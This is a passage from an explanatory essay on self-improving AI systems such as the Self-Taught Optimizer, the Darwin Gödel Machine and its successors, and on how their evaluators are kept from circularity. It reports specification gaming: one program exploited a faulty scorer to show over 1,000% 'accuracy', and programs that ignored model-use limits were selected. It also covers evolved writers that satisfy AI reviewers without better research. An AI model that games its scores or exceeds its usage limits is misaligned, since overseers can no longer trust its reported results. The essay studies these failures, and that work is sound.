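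The sum covers n tasks chosen by the researchers, and each task consists of a utility function u and an initial solution s. The improver is itself a piece of code with a score, so it can work on itself:

1. The researchers write a simple improver, which asks the model for several candidate solutions and returns the one with the highest utility.
2. They give the improver its own code as the solution to improve, and the average above as the utility function.
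3. They replace the improver with the code it returns.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the main experiment, a solution had to predict the correct labels for new strings of ten bits, based on labelled examples. Each label showed whether certain unknown positions contained an odd number of 1s, but some of the example labels were wrong. The first improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first few rounds. GPT-4 proposed standard search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and building on those.

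The researchers then took one of the better improvers and tested it on five tasks that had played no part in its development.

| Task | First improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing grids of strings | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden rule without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

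So the improver had learned something about improving code in general. But the score measures only how good its solutions are, and an improver that produces better solutions may not be better at improving itself. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 12% of runs gained at least 3%. Some of GPT-3.5's changes didn't harm short solutions but damaged the improver's longer code. The language model stayed the same throughout, so any improvement was only in the code that called it.

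An early version of the hidden-rule task had a faulty scoring function. It added up the correct predictions and divided by the number of tests, but did not check the format of the predictions. One program returned them in a different format and got an "accuracy" of over 1,000%, which counted as a huge improvement because the score was the system's only standard. Similarly, when the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on model use, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, and the improver selected them. In both cases, the loop worked as designed, but it maximised the score rather than the ability the researchers wanted to measure.

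### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, but it keeps many versions instead of one. The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent examines its past test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

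After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of software tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts and choose the best. An agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so its gains were not limited to the test it was developed on. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded.

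This system maximises the share of coding tasks solved. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at these tasks will also be better at rewriting itself, since that is a coding task too. Learning to write better poems would not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

Even for coding, the assumption is only roughly right. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared each agent's rating with the best score among its descendants. The ratings used by the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of only 0.29 with those later scores on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 0.38 on Polyglot. They therefore proposed rating an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

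CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. U is the share of coding tasks an agent solves, and the maximum is over the clade of agent a when the search ends. Since the system can't know which descendants an agent will have, it estimates CMP using the share of tests that the whole clade has passed so far.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two offspring pass 8 and 7. Agent B passes only 8, but its offspring pass 13 and 14. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 27 of 60 tests (45%), while B's has passed 35 (58%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore favour B as the parent of the next agent.

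This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. To make the comparison fair, the researchers excluded the branch containing the most successful descendant from each estimate. The effect on the final agents was smaller. Starting from 40% on the 60 tasks, the new method reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. But the new method used 517 hours of processor time instead of 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

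Clade metaproductivity is the closest any of these systems comes to a goal of getting better at improvement. A poor coder can rank above a good one if its descendants do well. But the formula contains U, so each line of descendants must eventually produce something that passes coding tests. If we removed the tests and rated agents only by their descendants' ratings, the definition would be circular, just as the pure goal of power is.

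Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the exact CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. The hypothetical Gödel machine's utility in this theorem is therefore also success on coding tasks.

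### An improvement procedure that can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should change next. A second program could improve that procedure, but then a third would have to improve the second, and so on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this regress by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes in a single program that can edit both.

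Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the design on coding, reviewing research papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematical solutions. Agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics were also good at producing new graders for mathematics. Almost all of this advantage came from the part that makes changes, which suggests that skill at improvement can partly carry over from one field to another. However, they measured that skill by how well the new graders performed. They also kept the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents fixed in the main experiments. They say their results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

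Other systems differ in when the agent improves itself, but the purpose of the improvement is the same. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), alters its own tools while working on a software problem, not in a separate period of self-improvement. It still succeeds only by solving the problem.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that systems rely on outside tests because language models are unreliable judges of their own work. They cite evidence that models often make their reasoning worse when asked to correct it without outside feedback. In their view, no deployed system has convincingly achieved recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense.

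### When the evaluator changes too

A fixed test becomes less useful once most agents do well on it, and some tasks, such as writing a good research paper, have no automatic test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore let the evaluators improve alongside the agents. The evaluators are also AI agents, such as a reviewer that accepts or rejects papers.

This could easily bring the circularity back. Suppose the system kept the writers that the reviewer scored highest, and kept the reviewer that gave those writers the highest scores. It would then keep a reviewer that accepted everything, and every paper would count as a success, just as every answer from the calculator counts as right.

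The Red Queen Gödel Machine prevents this in two ways. It divides the search into periods and keeps the evaluator fixed within each one, so that all agents face the same standard. At the end of a period, it compares the evaluator with possible replacements on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers already accepted or rejected. If half the papers in the set had been rejected, a reviewer that accepted everything would be right only half the time. When a new evaluator does better, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one.

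The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, so that a lucky result on a few examples doesn't decide it. For example, an evaluator that is right on 85 examples out of 100 can rank above one that is right on 9 out of 10, despite its lower raw score. If we treat all accuracies as equally likely before testing and take the fifth percentile of the plausible values afterwards, the first gets about 78% and the second about 64%.

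For coding, the system uses both ordinary tests and an evolving code reviewer. On the benchmark DeepSWE, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running at low effort, its best agent passed 82.1% of the tasks kept out of the search. The best agent from a search with fixed evaluators passed 75.0%, and the model in a standard program passed 68.8%. On Polyglot, with a different model, the gain was smaller, from 69.9% with fixed evaluators to 71.7%, but the search cost less.

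The results for writing are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer developed with a fixed reviewer. But individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers, and one of the four was the team's own evolved reviewer. The writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but its research may not have improved.

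Mathematical proofs were a harder test. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, slightly more than a human-designed prover, which averaged 4.07. But the human-designed prover earned full marks on 55% of problems, compared with 48.3% for the evolved one.

The known answers don't prevent every kind of error. In a post about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. They responded by rewarding each new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted, while still requiring it to do well on the known answers. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both kinds of paper. This correction makes sense if the two kinds are equally good, but it rewards the reviewer for rejecting those papers whether or not they deserved it.

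Iacob and colleagues accept that the fixed examples also limit the evaluator to what those examples can measure. They hope to add other objectives, but think known answers must remain part of the standard to keep the system from drifting. The evaluator can therefore change without making the goal circular, because each new evaluator is still judged against a standard outside the loop. The fixed target in Wang's formulation serves the same purpose.

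### Does the program want a high score?

Programs selected for meeting an objective don't necessarily have that objective as a goal. A breeder may select horses for speed, but a horse may run because it enjoys running or because the others are running. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent for opening chests, but it learned to pursue keys.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the selection rule is outside the agents. Each agent receives a coding problem and tries to solve it, and when an agent edits itself, the system gives it the proposed change as another problem to solve. If someone took the best agent from the archive and asked it to fix a bug, nothing in the design would make it upgrade itself instead. The search doesn't change the language model inside the agent, so it can't have given the model a new goal, although the surrounding code could contain instructions that act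 like one.

The Self-Taught Optimizer is a less clear case, because the improver gives the language model a description of the score to raise, and the model may be aiming at that score while it answers. The Gödel machine is the strongest candidate for having a goal of its own, since its utility function is part of the machine and determines which rewrites it makes. But in Schmidhuber's main example, that goal is to maximise reward, and self-improvement is a means to it.

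Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future system might retrain its own language model as well as rewrite the surrounding code. Selection could then shape the model's goals, and self-improvement might change from a means of scoring well into a goal in itself. To test for this, researchers could offer the system an upgrade that made it faster at rewriting itself but permanently worse at every task in its tests. The system would refuse if its goal were high scores, but might accept if it valued self-improvement for its own sake.
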